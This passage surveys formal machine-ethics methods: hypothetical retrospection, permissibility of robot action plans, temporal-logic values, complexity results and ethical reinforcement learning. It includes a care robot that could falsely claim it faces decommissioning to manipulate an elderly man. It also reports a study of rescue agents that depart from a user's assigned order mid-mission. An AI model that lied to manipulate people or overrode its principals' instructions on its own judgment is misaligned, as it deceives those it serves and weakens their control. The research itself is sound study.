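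| Passing (+1), and a rule against misusing data | 1 | 0.7 | Ignore |

The first three results necessarily follow expected value. In the third, recommending has an expected value of 0.54 − 0.25 = 0.29, compared with 0.30 for ignoring.

The fourth uses a lexicographic ranking of values, which the researchers call utility classes. They introduced these for cases such as a choice between an apple and a coin toss for a holiday in Hawaii, where no number of apples seems to equal the holiday. They acknowledge the drawback that the program would give up a lifetime's supply of apples for a minute chance of the holiday.

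In the fifth, the theories conflict. Recommending the book breaks the data rule in every branch, so it is never defensible. Ignoring the book is indefensible only if the student fails, which has a probability of 0.7. The program therefore ignores the book.

A method like this can produce reasons in a form that people recognise. If the student fails and complains, the library can reply that a recommendation would certainly have misused other people's data. The student can then see which principle the decision was based on and argue with it. Kolker and colleagues think that this resemblance to ordinary argument will make such systems easier to explain and more acceptable to the people they affect. That is plausible, but they did not test the explanations on anyone.

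The method can also use any theory that can answer the two questions. The 2023 paper tried only utilitarian values and a rule, and left virtue ethics to future work. Because the questions compare actions, a rule always leaves the program at least one option, whereas a fixed risk threshold can exclude them all.

### What the score leaves out

Non-acceptability measures how likely an indefensible outcome is but not how bad it would be. Suppose the numbers in the last row came from a hospital, where a recommendation based on other patients' records would raise someone's chance of survival from 30% to 54%. The scores would still be 1 and 0.7, and the machine would still withhold the recommendation. In the 2025 version, stakeholders can rank one theory above another, but if they ranked survival above privacy, the slightest improvement in someone's chances would justify any misuse of data. Hansson's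 fallback rule takes into account how serious each failing is, but he offers no way to measure seriousness, which a programmer would need.

The score also depends on how the programmer divides up the outcomes. In words, the 2025 definition counts an indefensible outcome once for each theory that condemns it, but the formula printed with it multiplies the outcome's probability by the number of attacks. Kolker and colleagues treat the two as equivalent, but they give different results in the library case with the data rule. Recommending the book leads to four different outcomes in which the student passes, depending on whether the student used the book and whether anyone found out. All four attack the outcome in which the library ignores the book and the student fails, so the formula gives ignoring a score of 4 × 0.7, or 2.8. Both outcomes of ignoring attack every outcome of recommending, which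 gives recommending a score of 2. The formula therefore favours recommending the book, while the wording favours ignoring it. If the programmer merged the four passes into one, ignoring would score 0.7 and the formula would favour it too, even though the merged distinctions are irrelevant under both theories.

Counting each outcome once, as the 2023 version does, removes this problem but not a related one. Suppose the programmer adds a one-in-a-thousand chance that the recommended book earns the student a distinction. A distinction is worth 2 and is impossible without the book. That outcome beats an ordinary pass, so it attacks even the branch in which the library ignores the book and the student passes. The non-acceptability of ignoring the book rises from 0.7 to 1, and the two actions tie. The added chance removes the difference between them, though it hardly changes what the student can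 expect.

The program also simplifies Hansson's method by looking back only from the end of each branch. Hansson wants people to look back from any moment at which a choice might be hard to defend, and to judge everything that led up to it. Suppose the home-care robot waits forty minutes before calling an ambulance and the person on the floor recovers fully. The wait may seem harmless a week later, but not after the person has spent twenty minutes in pain. A programmer can partly fix this by recording the pain as an event in the branch, and the 2023 program checks whether any event along the way broke a rule. Kolker and colleagues leave open whether making someone unhappy still counts if the machine has compensated them by the end.

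The second critical question also needs probabilities, and the program acts on any difference between them. In the third version of the library case, a gap of 0.01 in expected value settles the choice, even though all the inputs are guesses. Hansson thinks that a doctor with solid evidence that one drug cures 80% of patients and another 70% is probably obliged to prescribe the first, but that she has more freedom to choose either if the figures are unreliable. He allows arguments from probability but does not require a number for every event. *Conceptualising morally permissible risk imposition without quantified individual risks* goes further, arguing that moral principles should not rely on numerical risks to individuals, because people can seldom quantify everything that they reasonably think affects the risk. If that is right, the program often needs an input that nobody can supply, while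 Hansson's original procedure can do without it.

### Does looking back add anything?

Hansson himself raises the most basic objection. The imagined judge has only the decision-maker's current knowledge and values, so it seems simpler to evaluate the options directly than to imagine judging them in retrospect. He replies that picturing an outcome in detail makes people take it more seriously and can change their minds, much as imagining another person's point of view can. It also reminds them who is exposing whom to danger and who benefits. He summarizes the method for risk managers as "make a decision that you can defend also if an accident happens".

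This is a good reply for people, but it is a claim about psychology, and Hansson had no data from people using the procedure. He notes that after real accidents, people mostly disagree about who should have taken precautions and seldom about which precautions were needed. He hopes that imagining accidents in advance might produce some of the same agreement about precautions. But responsibility may require more than being able to defend a decision. *Responsible risking, forethought, and the case of germline gene editing* (2023) proposes a "Forethought Condition", under which people should not make plans that would leave them unable to meet their responsibilities. The factory owner, for example, might have an excellent defence for not installing sprinklers but no money to help the workers who were burned.

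Hansson's reply is much weaker for a machine. A program that multiplies 0.001 by −1000 already accounts for the accident without a vivid picture of it. Kolker and colleagues instead say that looking back gives a machine a procedure for choosing and justifying actions. That is useful, but a program with a good account of risk could do the same without any imagined future if it compared actions under several theories and printed its reasons.

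The second step of Hansson's procedure, the deliberate search for the branches in which a choice would be hardest to defend, is the part most likely to help a machine. Someone who lists only the likely effects of recommending a book may never think of the other students finding out. The 2023 program does not do this search, because a person gives it the branches. Kolker and colleagues suggest that a planning algorithm could generate them, but do not yet know whether it would be fast enough for ordinary problems.

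## Judging a whole plan when its effects are known

Suppose the home-care robot has to get its resident to hospital for a cataract operation, and the taxi comes at eight. The early start lowers her welfare by 1 point, and the operation raises it by 50. If the robot judged each action by its immediate effect, it would have to let her sleep and miss the operation, because waking her makes her worse off at that moment.

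In *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*, Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel (2019; extended in 2020) judge a plan as a whole, because an action that lowers welfare for a while may be a necessary step towards a much better end. They still assume that every effect is known, which excludes plans with probabilistic effects.

The idea of a planner that avoids harm is older than the field of machine ethics. Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics*, asked how to define harm formally, how a program could avoid it without too much computation, and what the program should do when avoiding harm conflicts with its goal.

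### The planning model

A planning problem, as Lindner and colleagues set it up, has these parts:

- Variables describe the world, and each has a few possible values. A lever, for example, is either left or right. A variable with a particular value is a fact, and a state is a complete set of facts.
- Actions are what the agent can do. Each has preconditions, which must be true before the agent can act, and effects, which can depend on the state.
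- Events happen at fixed times, whatever the agent does, as long as their own preconditions are true.
- The goal is a set of facts that must be true at the end.
- Moral values are numbers attached to facts and to the agent's actions. A negative number means bad, zero means neutral and a positive number means good.

The value of a state *s*, written u(*s*), is the sum of the values of its facts. An action also has its own value, which may differ from the value of its effects. *Towards Contrastive Explanations for Comparing the Ethics of Plans* (Krarup, Krivic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a care robot whose goal is to get Frank, an elderly man, to exercise. It can beg him or tell him falsely that it will be decommissioned unless he stays healthy. Frank gets fitter either way, but lying has a negative value in itself and begging is neutral.

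### What makes a plan permissible

In the table below, π is a plan with actions a₀, a₁ and so on, and s(π) is its final state. A harm is any fact with a negative value.

| Principle | A plan is permissible if | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Deontological | None of its actions is bad in itself | u(aᵢ) ≥ 0 for every aᵢ in π |
| Utilitarian | No reachable state is better than the one it ends in | u(s(π)) ≥ u(s′) for every reachable state s′ |
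| Do-no-harm | Leaving out some of its actions could not have avoided any harm present at the end | For every harm f in s(π), f is in s(π′) for every π′ made by deleting actions from π |
| Asimovian | No plan whatsoever could have avoided any harm present at the end | For every harm f in s(π), f is in s(π′) for every possible plan π′ |
| Do-no-instrumental-harm | No harm present at the end was a means to the goal | No harm f in s(π) is a means to a goal fact |

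The Asimovian principle is named after Asimov's first law, which also forbids a robot from letting people come to harm through inaction. It is stricter than do-no-harm because the possible alternatives include the same plan with some actions deleted.

To test whether a harm was a means to the goal, the program deletes only the harm from the effects of one or more actions and runs the plan again. If any such deletion makes the plan fail to reach the goal, the harm was a means; otherwise, it was a side effect.

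The principle of double effect, which has a long history in moral philosophy, allows some harmful side effects in pursuit of a good end. Lindner and colleagues turn it into five conditions:

1. The plan is permissible under the deontological principle.
2. At least one goal fact is good: u(f) > 0 for some f in the goal.
3. No goal fact is bad: u(f) ≥ 0 for every f in the goal.
4. The plan is permissible under the do-no-instrumental-harm principle.
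5. The final state is good overall: u(s(π)) > 0.

### The two trolley cases

In the switch case, a runaway tram will kill five people unless a bystander pulls a lever to divert it to a side track, where it will kill one man. In the footbridge case, the only way to save the five is to push a big man off a bridge into the tram's path, killing him.

Lindner and colleagues give the agent one action in each case, pulling or pushing, and treat the tram's movement as an event. In the switch case, the tram takes whichever track the lever selects at time 1 and kills whoever is there at time 2. The goal is for the five to be alive. Their survival is worth +5 and their deaths −5, while the one man's survival is worth +1 and his death −1. Pulling the lever is worth 0 and pushing is worth −1. The final state is therefore worth 5 − 1 = 4 in both cases if the agent acts, and 1 − 5 = −4 if it does nothing.

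| Principle | Pull the lever | Push the man | Do nothing, in either case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deontological | Permissible | Impermissible | Permissible |
| Utilitarian | Permissible | Permissible | Impermissible |
| Do-no-harm | Impermissible | Impermissible | Permissible |
| Asimovian | Impermissible | Impermissible | Impermissible |
| Do-no-instrumental-harm | Permissible | Impermissible | Permissible |
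| Double effect | Permissible | Impermissible | Impermissible |

Many people think that pulling the lever is acceptable and pushing the big man is not, and three of the principles give the same verdicts. Do-no-instrumental-harm separates the two cases by the deletion test. The five would still be saved if the man on the side track survived, so his death is a side effect. The big man's death is a means, because the tram would kill the five if the push did not leave him dead on the track.

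The Asimovian principle forbids every option the agent has, because whatever the agent does, somebody dies whom a different choice would have saved. Hawley's risk threshold likewise ruled out every option for the doctor who had thirty patients.

### When a plan causes a harm

The do-no-harm principle depends on an account of causing harm. Under the usual counterfactual test, a single action caused a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. The obvious extension of this test, comparing a whole plan with doing nothing, gives the wrong answer when the plan removes a harm and then restores it.

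Suppose the robot enters the kitchen and finds gas leaking from the hob. It turns the gas off, and later turns it on again and leaves it unlit.

| Actions the robot performs | Is gas leaking at the end? |
|---|---|
| Off, then on | Yes |
| Only off | No |
| Only on | Yes |
| Neither | Yes |

The plan leaves things no worse than doing nothing would have. But the kitchen was safe once the robot had turned the gas off, and turning it on again made it dangerous. If only that second action is deleted, the kitchen stays safe. The action therefore caused the harm, and the plan is impermissible.

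Deleting actions one at a time is not enough either. If the robot opens two unlit burners in a safe kitchen, and each would fill the room with gas on its own, the harm disappears only when both actions are deleted. The test therefore has to cover every subset of the plan's actions, and a plan with *n* actions has 2ⁿ subsets. If deleting one action makes a later one impossible, the program skips the later one too and continues with the rest of the plan.

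The test for means also has to consider deleting different subsets of an effect's occurrences, as two examples from Lindner and colleagues show. If an agent switches on a lamp and lights a candle to make an object visible, the light is a means, but deleting it from only one of the two actions leaves the object visible. Deleting every occurrence of an effect can also miss a means. When an agent presses a toggle switch twice, removing both presses does not change the light's final state, but removing one does.

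A plan can pass the do-no-harm test and still fail the do-no-instrumental-harm test, even though a plan that causes no harm seems unable to use harm as a means. Lindner and colleagues show this with an abstract case, but a household example also works. Suppose a vase will slide off a shelf and break at nine o'clock whatever the robot does. The robot smashes it at five to eight, and the noise wakes the resident in time for her taxi. The plan passes do-no-harm because the vase would have ended up broken anyway. It fails do-no-instrumental-harm because the resident would have overslept without the early breakage, so the robot used the breakage as a means of waking her.

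### What the modeller decides

These verdicts depend heavily on who writes the model. The deontological principle separates the two trolley cases only because Lindner and colleagues gave pushing a value of −1 and pulling a value of 0. They give no rule for choosing these numbers and deliberately do not require an action's value to be consistent with the values of its effects.

The choice of variables also matters. The footbridge model uses a single fact, "dead on track", to describe the big man after the push. Suppose the modeller instead records separately where he is and whether he is alive. His body on the track stops the tram, and his location has no moral value. If the program deletes his death from the effects of the push, the five still survive, so his death is now a side effect and the push passes the do-no-instrumental-harm test. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness. The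 double-effect principle would still forbid the push, but only because of the −1.

An earlier formal version of double effect, in Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (2017), is less sensitive to this choice. It tests whether a harm is a means by removing the people and objects involved in it. The big man's death counts as a means, however the modeller describes it, because nothing stops the tram without him. The death of the man on the side track does not, because the five are still saved if he is absent. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord acknowledge that the test works badly when a harm and a benefit involve the same thing. A scar left by an operation would seem to count as a means to the cure, since without the patient there is no cure.

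The biggest gap is the treatment of temporary harm. The utilitarian principle adds up the values of facts in the final state only, so it can miss suffering that ends before then, as can the program for hypothetical retrospection. The do-no-harm principle also allows a plan to cause harm and heal it later, which one of Weld and Etzioni's versions forbids. Lindner and colleagues leave it to the modeller to record such harms as lasting facts, so the modeller must foresee every harm that matters.

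### Values that cover the whole course of a plan

Another solution is to write the values themselves as statements about sequences of states. Linear temporal logic is a formal language for this, with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". *Logic-Based Ethical Planning* (Grandi, Lorini and colleagues, 2022) uses it to express a robot's values and goals. A value such as "never annoy anyone" covers every moment of a plan. The language can also express rules about order, such as closing an outside door immediately after opening it in cold weather.

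Their example is a robot that delivers blood in a hospital and finds someone in its way. It can ask the person to move, which causes a delay, or sound an air horn, which is annoying and also dangerous near an operating theatre. The most important value is never to do anything dangerous, and the next is never to annoy anyone. The robot also has two goals, to arrive and to arrive without delay.

Grandi and colleagues compare plans lexicographically, using lower-ranked values only to break ties. A setting called the morality level determines where the goals rank.

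| Situation | Ranking | Plan chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Routine delivery, far from the theatre | Danger, annoyance, goals | Ask |
| Urgent delivery, far from the theatre | Danger, goals, annoyance | Sound the horn |
| Urgent delivery, near the theatre | Danger, goals, annoyance | Ask |

A third setting would put the goals above everything else, so the robot would sound the horn beside an operating theatre. Grandi and colleagues recommend blocking that setting. They also admit that their language handles matters of degree poorly. "Never annoy anyone" is either satisfied or broken, and in its simple form one blast of the horn counts the same as twenty.

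The ranking can have odd results. *Moral Planning Agents with LTL Values* (Grandi, Lorini and Parker, 2023) describes a childcare robot with three values, in descending order: each of two children ends up with a toy, nobody takes a toy from anybody else, and the children end up with equal numbers of toys. With two toys, the robot gives one to each child and satisfies all three values. With one toy, it gives the toy to one of the children. If equality is ranked first and the toy requirement last, the robot keeps the toy, because the children then have equal numbers of toys, zero each.

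The 2023 paper also covers agents that do not know what others will do. The obvious rules for comparing plans often don't settle what such an agent should do. An agent that compares plans by their best possible result has no reason to empty a bin, since in the best case someone else does it. An agent that compares them by their worst possible result has no reason to tidy the toys, because in the worst case the children undo whatever it does. Grandi, Lorini and Parker therefore add a test of anticipated blame. If the agent left the bin and it stayed full, the agent would be to blame because it could have emptied it, so it empties the bin.

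### How hard the checks are

Computer scientists measure the difficulty of a problem by how the work grows with the size of the input, usually in the worst case. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size n, such as n² or n³. Most computer scientists call these problems tractable. NP is the class of problems for which a computer can verify a "yes" answer that quickly when given the right evidence, and co-NP is the equivalent class for "no" answers. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve using an amount of memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of n, however long it takes. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it.

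Lindner and colleagues proved where each principle falls.

| Principle | Difficulty of checking a plan | What the check involves |
|---|---|---|
| Deontological | In P | Looking at each action once |
| Do-no-harm, do-no-instrumental-harm, double effect | co-NP-complete | Comparing the plan with versions of itself that lack some actions or effects |
| Utilitarian, Asimovian | PSPACE-complete | Comparing the plan with everything the agent could have done |

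The proof for do-no-harm turns a logic puzzle into a plan. Each variable in the puzzle becomes an action, and keeping the action makes the variable true while deleting it makes the variable false. The proof sets up the remaining actions so that some choice of deletions avoids the final harm if and only if the puzzle has a solution. A harm test that was fast on every plan could therefore solve every such puzzle quickly, and nobody has found a method that does.

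Under the utilitarian principle, even a plan with one action can be this hard to judge. In the proof, that action earns one point, and an agent can earn a second point only by first reaching the goal of another planning problem, which can be arbitrarily hard. Checking whether the one-action plan is permissible therefore requires determining whether the other problem has a solution.

The same pattern holds for values expressed in temporal logic. Grandi and colleagues showed in 2022 that a program can quickly compare two given plans, but that checking that no better plan exists is PSPACE-complete. A robot can therefore easily explain why it preferred its plan to one a user suggests, by naming the highest-ranked value on which the two plans differ, but it may be unable to show that its plan was the best available. When other agents' plans are unknown, even comparing two plans is PSPACE-complete.

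Stenseke (2023), in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, extends this kind of analysis to moral theory in general and introduces it with a salad bar. If the taste of each ingredient did not depend on the others, a customer could visit each one once and take the good ones. But pineapple and sun-dried tomatoes may both be delicious and still be horrible together. The customer then has to consider combinations, and *n* ingredients make 2ⁿ − 1 salads. At one salad a second, 30 ingredients would take about 34 years. At a billion a second, 50 ingredients would take 13 days and 60 would take about 37 years. (Stenseke's text gives 37 billion years, which is a slip.)

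Actions interact in the same way. Calling an ambulance and unlocking the door are worth far more together than separately, and giving two medicines may be worse than giving either alone. Choosing the best combination of *n* interacting actions, including the option of doing nothing, can take up to 2ⁿ evaluations, and more if their order matters.

### What worst-case results show

Stenseke concludes from results like these, and similar ones about causal inference, logic and learning, that "perfect moral machines are impossible". The conclusion holds for a demanding sense of "perfect", in which a machine finds the best answer in every possible situation in a reasonable time.

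Most of the results also assume that P and NP are different classes, which most computer scientists expect but nobody has proved. If they do differ, no method can be both fast and correct on every input for any of the complete problems in the table. If they were the same, a fast do-no-harm check would exist, but the utilitarian check might still be intractable, because nobody has shown that PSPACE problems would then be easy too.

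The salad bar example holds without the assumption if the customer's tastes follow no pattern. Any salad the customer has not considered could then be the best one, so the customer must consider every salad to be sure of finding it. But moral values usually follow patterns. For example, whether the robot waters the plants makes no difference to the value of calling an ambulance, and a program that uses this fact can consider the two separately.

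Worst-case results also don't show that ordinary cases are hard. A computer can check all 1,024 subsets of a ten-action plan almost instantly, although a fifty-action plan has more than a thousand trillion. The utilitarian check is in the same complexity class as finding a plan with no ethics involved, which is PSPACE-complete in general. Robots still use planners to tidy children's rooms and inspect underwater equipment.

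The results are most useful for showing designers what they have to give up. Stenseke describes this as a trade-off between the ideal and the feasible, which matters most in systems that have little time to decide, such as a self-driving ambulance. Stenseke's Moral Tractability Thesis applies the same reasoning to people. If limits on computation also constrain human moral thinking, a moral theory cannot reasonably require its followers to solve problems that are intractable for them.

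A designer can give up the full definition of causing harm. Krarup, Lindner and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations*, count a plan as causing a harm if the harm is present at the end and some action in the plan had it as an effect. No subsets need to be checked, and a planner can apply the rule while it searches by recording which harms the plan's actions have produced and not finishing while any of them remains.

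The simpler rule still forbids turning the gas off and on again. It gives a different answer about the vase, because the robot's action broke the vase, even though it would have broken anyway. The rule could also miss a harm that an action causes through a later event, such as a tram arriving after somebody pulls a lever. Krarup and colleagues avoid this in their own trolley model by making the man's death a direct effect of pulling the lever.

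### Planners that check as they go

A robot may also have to change its plan while carrying it out. Some planners handle this by leaving moral judgement to separate programs. Hayshi, Taheri and colleagues (2025), in *A New Planning Agent Architecture that Efficiently Integrates an Online Planner*, use this approach to transfer datasets between servers, which raises legal and ethical problems such as privacy and bias. In such a system, the planner proposes several plans, a legal checker discards the unlawful ones, and an ethical checker picks the best of the rest. The agent performs the first action, then repeats the process with whatever it has learned.

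Because the checkers are separate, someone can update the legal rules without rebuilding the planner. But the order of the checks is a moral decision, because the legal checker rejects a plan that breaks a minor regulation to prevent a serious harm before the ethical checker can assess it.

In *Moral Rebel Agents*, Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo (2026) study agents that may depart from an order while carrying it out. A user tells a rescue vehicle to save a particular person on a grid that also contains four other victims and several hazard zones. Each victim has a deadline, and the vehicle can carry two people. The agents all use the same hierarchical planner, which breaks large tasks into smaller ones, and differ only in their rules for changing the task list during the mission. The deontic agent, for example, replaces its next move if another move would keep it out of a hazard zone.

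Muñoz-Avila and colleagues ran five agents on 1,000 random scenarios, once with hazard zones that slowed the vehicle and once with zones that did not. The table gives the results without the slowdown.

| Agent | Stops for other victims | Avoids hazard zones | Protects the assigned rescue | Assigned person saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amoral | No | No | No | 100% |
| Utilitarian | Yes | No | No | 63.3% |
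| Deontic | No | Yes | No | 81.1% |
| Utilitarian-deontic | Yes | Yes | No | 50.7% |
| Dutiful | Yes | Yes | Yes | 81.1% |

The dutiful agent stops for someone else only if it can still reach the assigned person in time. It still saved more people than the utilitarian-deontic agent, averaging 1.54 per mission compared with 1.36. When hazard zones caused delays, the amoral agent's success rate fell to 72.6%, below the deontic agent's 81.3%, because delays on its direct routes used up the time before the deadline.

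Muñoz-Avila and colleagues take the results to show the limits of purely utilitarian reasoning, but their utilitarian agent only compares the present state with the state just after it has picked up another victim, so it does not judge whole plans. Carrying someone adds 50 points and each unit of time subtracts 1, so a three-square detour over safe ground gains 47 points and the agent takes it. If the assigned person dies ten minutes later as a result, the loss of 100 points comes too late to affect the decision.

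The same mistake would have left the resident asleep on the morning of her operation, but here a small immediate gain hides a larger loss. In the version with delays, the dutiful agent saved more people on average than any other agent. An agent that chose the mission plan with the best final result, as the utilitarian principle for plans requires, could have saved at least as many. But it would have had to search through whole missions to find that plan, which these agents avoid by repairing one step at a time.

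## Choosing a policy when every step has uncertain results

When an action can turn out in several ways, a fixed plan may fail at the first step. A policy covers every state that may arise, and the standard model for comparing policies is the Markov decision process. It has four parts:

- a set of states
- a set of actions
- the probability P(s′ | s, a) of reaching each next state s′ after action a in state s
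- a reward R(s, a, s′), which is a number for how good or bad that step is

"Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, however the agent got there.

Kolker and colleagues illustrate their 2025 planner with a small problem of this kind, which the legal philosopher Jules Coleman discussed in 1992. Hal, a diabetic, has lost his insulin through no fault of his own, and a new supply will arrive in two hours. His neighbour Carla has insulin, but he does not have permission to enter her house and take it. At the start of each hour, Hal can wait or steal. If he waits, he has a 0.6 probability of dying within the hour. If he steals, the probability is 0.6 that both survive, 0.15 that only Hal dies, 0.15 that only Carla dies and 0.1 that both die. Each death counts for −10.

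### Working backwards

The usual way to find the best policy is to start with the last decision and work back. The value of a state is the value of the best action available there:

V(s) = max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) × [R(s, a, s′) + V(s′)]

1. Suppose Hal is still alive at the start of the second hour. Waiting is worth 0.6 × (−10) = −6. Stealing is worth 0.15 × (−10) + 0.15 × (−10) + 0.1 × (−20) = −5. Stealing is better, so this state is worth −5.
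2. In the first hour, stealing is again worth −5. Waiting is worth 0.6 × (−10) + 0.4 × (−5) = −8, because Hal has a 0.4 chance of reaching the state from step 1.

The best policy is to steal at once. Waiting both hours is worth −6 + 0.4 × (−6) = −8.4, the worst of the three possibilities.

Working backwards saves a lot of computation in larger problems. With ten states, two actions and twenty steps, there are 2²⁰⁰ policies, but the method compares the two actions only 200 times. It works because rewards add up from step to step, so the best way to continue from a state does not depend on what came before.

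The calculation counts only deaths, but Hal's theft would wrong Carla even if she never needed the insulin. Researchers have proposed several ways to account for such wrongs.

### Moral value inside the reward

The simplest method is to subtract a penalty *w* for stealing. Stealing at once is then worth −5 − *w*, waiting an hour and then stealing is worth −8 − 0.4*w*, and waiting both hours is still worth −8.4. Stealing at once and waiting both hours are equally good when *w* is 3.4, which makes a theft about a third as bad as a death. Hal should steal at once if *w* is lower and wait both hours if it is higher.

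Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar, in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Designing Ethical Environments*, showed how to find a penalty that guarantees good behaviour, once that behaviour has been defined. They use reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns a policy by trial and error from rewards. The agent receives three rewards: one for its own task, a negative one for breaking norms and a positive one for praiseworthy acts. A policy is ethical if it gets the best achievable total on each of the last two rewards. Keeping these totals separate prevents an agent from accumulating praiseworthy acts while ignoring some of its obligations.

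They then prove that if an ethical policy exists, there is a weight *w* large enough that every policy maximising the task reward plus *w* times the ethical rewards is ethical. Such a policy is also the best at the task among ethical policies. The proof relies on the fact that each unethical policy becomes worse than an ethical one when *w* is large enough. Only finitely many policies need to be considered, so the largest weight needed for any of them rules out all the unethical ones.

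In the insulin case, suppose the task is to avoid deaths and each theft counts as one norm violation. Compared with waiting both hours, stealing at once raises the task score by 3.4 and adds one theft. Waiting and then stealing raises the score by 0.4 and adds an average of 0.4 thefts, a gain of 1 per theft. Hal therefore waits both hours if the weight on norms is above 3.4.

But suppose that saving lives is also praiseworthy. Stealing immediately gets the highest total for praise and waiting gets the highest total for norms, so no policy is best on both and the theorem does not apply. The guarantee holds only where a policy can satisfy every moral demand at once, so it does not cover dilemmas like Hal's. *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for designing ethical multi-agent environments* (Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar, 2023) extended the approach to several agents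 that learn together.

A designer can also put a ranking into the reward. According to Kolker and colleagues, a 2024 method by Stojanovski and others ranks avoiding harm above doing good and lets an action repair a value that an earlier action damaged.

Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, objects that moral rewards lean towards consequentialism because they score the rightness of an act by its results. The theft penalty above is a partial exception, since it attaches to the act itself and applies even if nobody is hurt. But the agent will still break the norm whenever doing so earns enough reward elsewhere, unless someone has worked out a penalty large enough to prevent this.

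Dargasz instead treats some duties as constraints and others as tasks to be learned. In her example, a delivery robot has to cross a narrow bridge with people on it, and sometimes someone falls into the river. The duty not to push people off is a constraint, which blocks certain moves. The duty to rescue is a task the robot has to learn, since blocking moves would not get anyone out of the water. A person acting as moral judge corrects the robot's mistakes, and the robot learns from these corrections which facts create duties and which duties take priority.

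### A moral principle as a constraint on the policy

Another approach leaves the reward unchanged and restricts the choice of policies. In *Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making*, Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein look for the policy that does best at the task among those that satisfy a moral principle. Arkin's ethical governor also separated the task from the ethics, but it vetoed one action at a time. Their principle applies to the whole policy, including everything the policy might lead to.

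They tried three principles on a simulated self-driving car, each a simplified version of a moral theory:

- Divine command: the car must have no chance of entering a forbidden state, such as driving above the speed limit.
- Prima facie duties: the expected total penalty for neglecting duties, such as driving carefully near pedestrians, must not exceed a tolerance.
- Virtue ethics: in each state, the car may only do what a moral exemplar has done in that state.

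They also measured the "price of morality", their term for how much worse the car does at its task than it would under the best policy that ignores ethics. The table shows the range over three journeys.

| Principle | Setting | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Divine command | No speeding | 15% to 20% |
| Divine command | Also no normal speed in heavy pedestrian traffic | 21% to 28% |
| Prima facie duties | Lowest tolerance | 16% to 24% |
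| Prima facie duties | Highest tolerance | 7% to 19% |
| Virtue ethics | Cautious exemplars | 21% to 28% |
| Virtue ethics | Exemplars also avoid highways and crowded places | 30% to 94% |

The stricter divine-command setting and the cautious exemplars have the same losses on all three journeys, because both make the car slow down in the same circumstances. Two moral theories can therefore differ on why an act is right and still lead to the same losses. The 94% figure comes from a single journey, so a designer who accepts a principle in general still needs to check its effects on particular routes.

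Svegliato and colleagues also asked seven planning and robotics experts to make a car follow a set of moral requirements, once by editing the reward and once by stating a constraint. With the constraint, all seven produced the best policy that met the requirements. With the reward, most produced a car that was either too aggressive or needlessly slow. Editing the reward took 45 minutes on average, compared with 24 for stating the constraint. Seven people is a small sample, but the result fits the insulin calculations, where raising *w* from 3.3 to 3.5 reverses the decision.

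Under a constraint against any theft, Hal must wait both hours. Suppose instead that he has a tolerance of 0.4 thefts on average. Waiting an hour and then stealing satisfies it, with a value of −8. But Hal could also steal at once with a probability of 0.4 and otherwise wait both hours. This also averages 0.4 thefts, and its value is higher, at 0.4 × (−5) + 0.6 × (−8.4) = −7.04. The best policy under a tolerance is therefore often to choose at random, with set probabilities, and the simulated car did drive at normal or high speed on its first road with some probability. Kolker and colleagues exclude random policies, partly because they think randomness is arguably unacceptable in an ethical decision, and Carla might well object to a random choice about whether to burgle her.

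Constraints can also rule out every policy. If Hal may not risk a death, he has no permitted policy. Svegliato and colleagues recommend that developers then rethink the system, and perhaps loosen the principle if that is safe. This is reasonable advice at the design stage, but it doesn't help a machine that is already in the situation. A policy may also satisfy a limit on an expected total when it starts but violate it halfway through.

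### Good averages and bad episodes

The average number of violations per episode, meaning one complete run of a task, may not show how the violations are distributed. An agent that commits one violation in each of ten episodes has the same average as an agent that commits ten in one episode and none in the other nine. If each violation kills an animal, the second agent's good behaviour in nine episodes does not undo the ten deaths in the other.

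In *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions*, Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley (2026) tested how much this matters. They trained agents in Craftax, a survival video game, and set up three moral problems in which the wrong act earns more points. In one, the agent can kill harmless animals for food or grow plants instead. In another, it can cut more than its share of wood.

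Let G be an episode's totals for points and violations, and let u be a function that scores those totals. The usual methods in effect maximise u(E[G]), the score of the average totals. The researchers' preferred method maximises E[u(G)], the average of the episodes' scores. Their u gives full credit for points if an episode stays within its limit on violations and almost none if it goes over. If u is a weighted sum, the two formulas give the same result, so no choice of weights can express a limit on each episode.

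Singh and colleagues could not tell the methods apart by their average points and violations. They then compared agents with similar average points on the worst tenth of episodes, with a limit of one violation per episode.

| Training method | Average violations in the worst tenth of episodes |
|---|---|
| Score each episode separately | 1.04 |
| Limit the average number of violations | 1.14 |
| Weigh points against violations | 2.20 |

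The per-episode agents also received a running total of their violations, which might have explained their success. But when the researchers gave the same information to agents trained with weights, those agents did not gain the same advantage. The gap between the first two rows is small, though, and an average limit may be good enough where a single extra violation is not serious. Per-episode training also does not guarantee that any particular episode will be free of violations, because both the game and the policy involve chance.

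### Letting several theories vote

All of these methods require someone to decide beforehand which moral considerations count and by how much. Ecoffet and Lehman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, keep moral theories separate and give each one a credence, the degree of belief that it is correct. The credences add up to 1.

The obvious way to use credences is to multiply each theory's value for an action by the credence in that theory and add up the results. This treats moral uncertainty like outcome uncertainty, but it requires the theories to share a scale. Suppose Hal gives equal credence to utilitarianism, with −10 for a death, and to a theory that condemns only theft. He should steal if a theft counts for −1 but wait if it counts for −10. The second theory implies that theft is worse than no theft, but it doesn't determine how a theft compares with a death on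 the utilitarian scale.

Ecoffet and Lehman therefore look for methods in which a theory's influence depends on its credence and not on the size of the numbers it uses. In the first method, Nash voting, a separate learning program represents each theory. Every program gets the same budget of votes for an episode and spends it for or against actions at each step. The agent weights the votes by credence and takes the action with the highest total.

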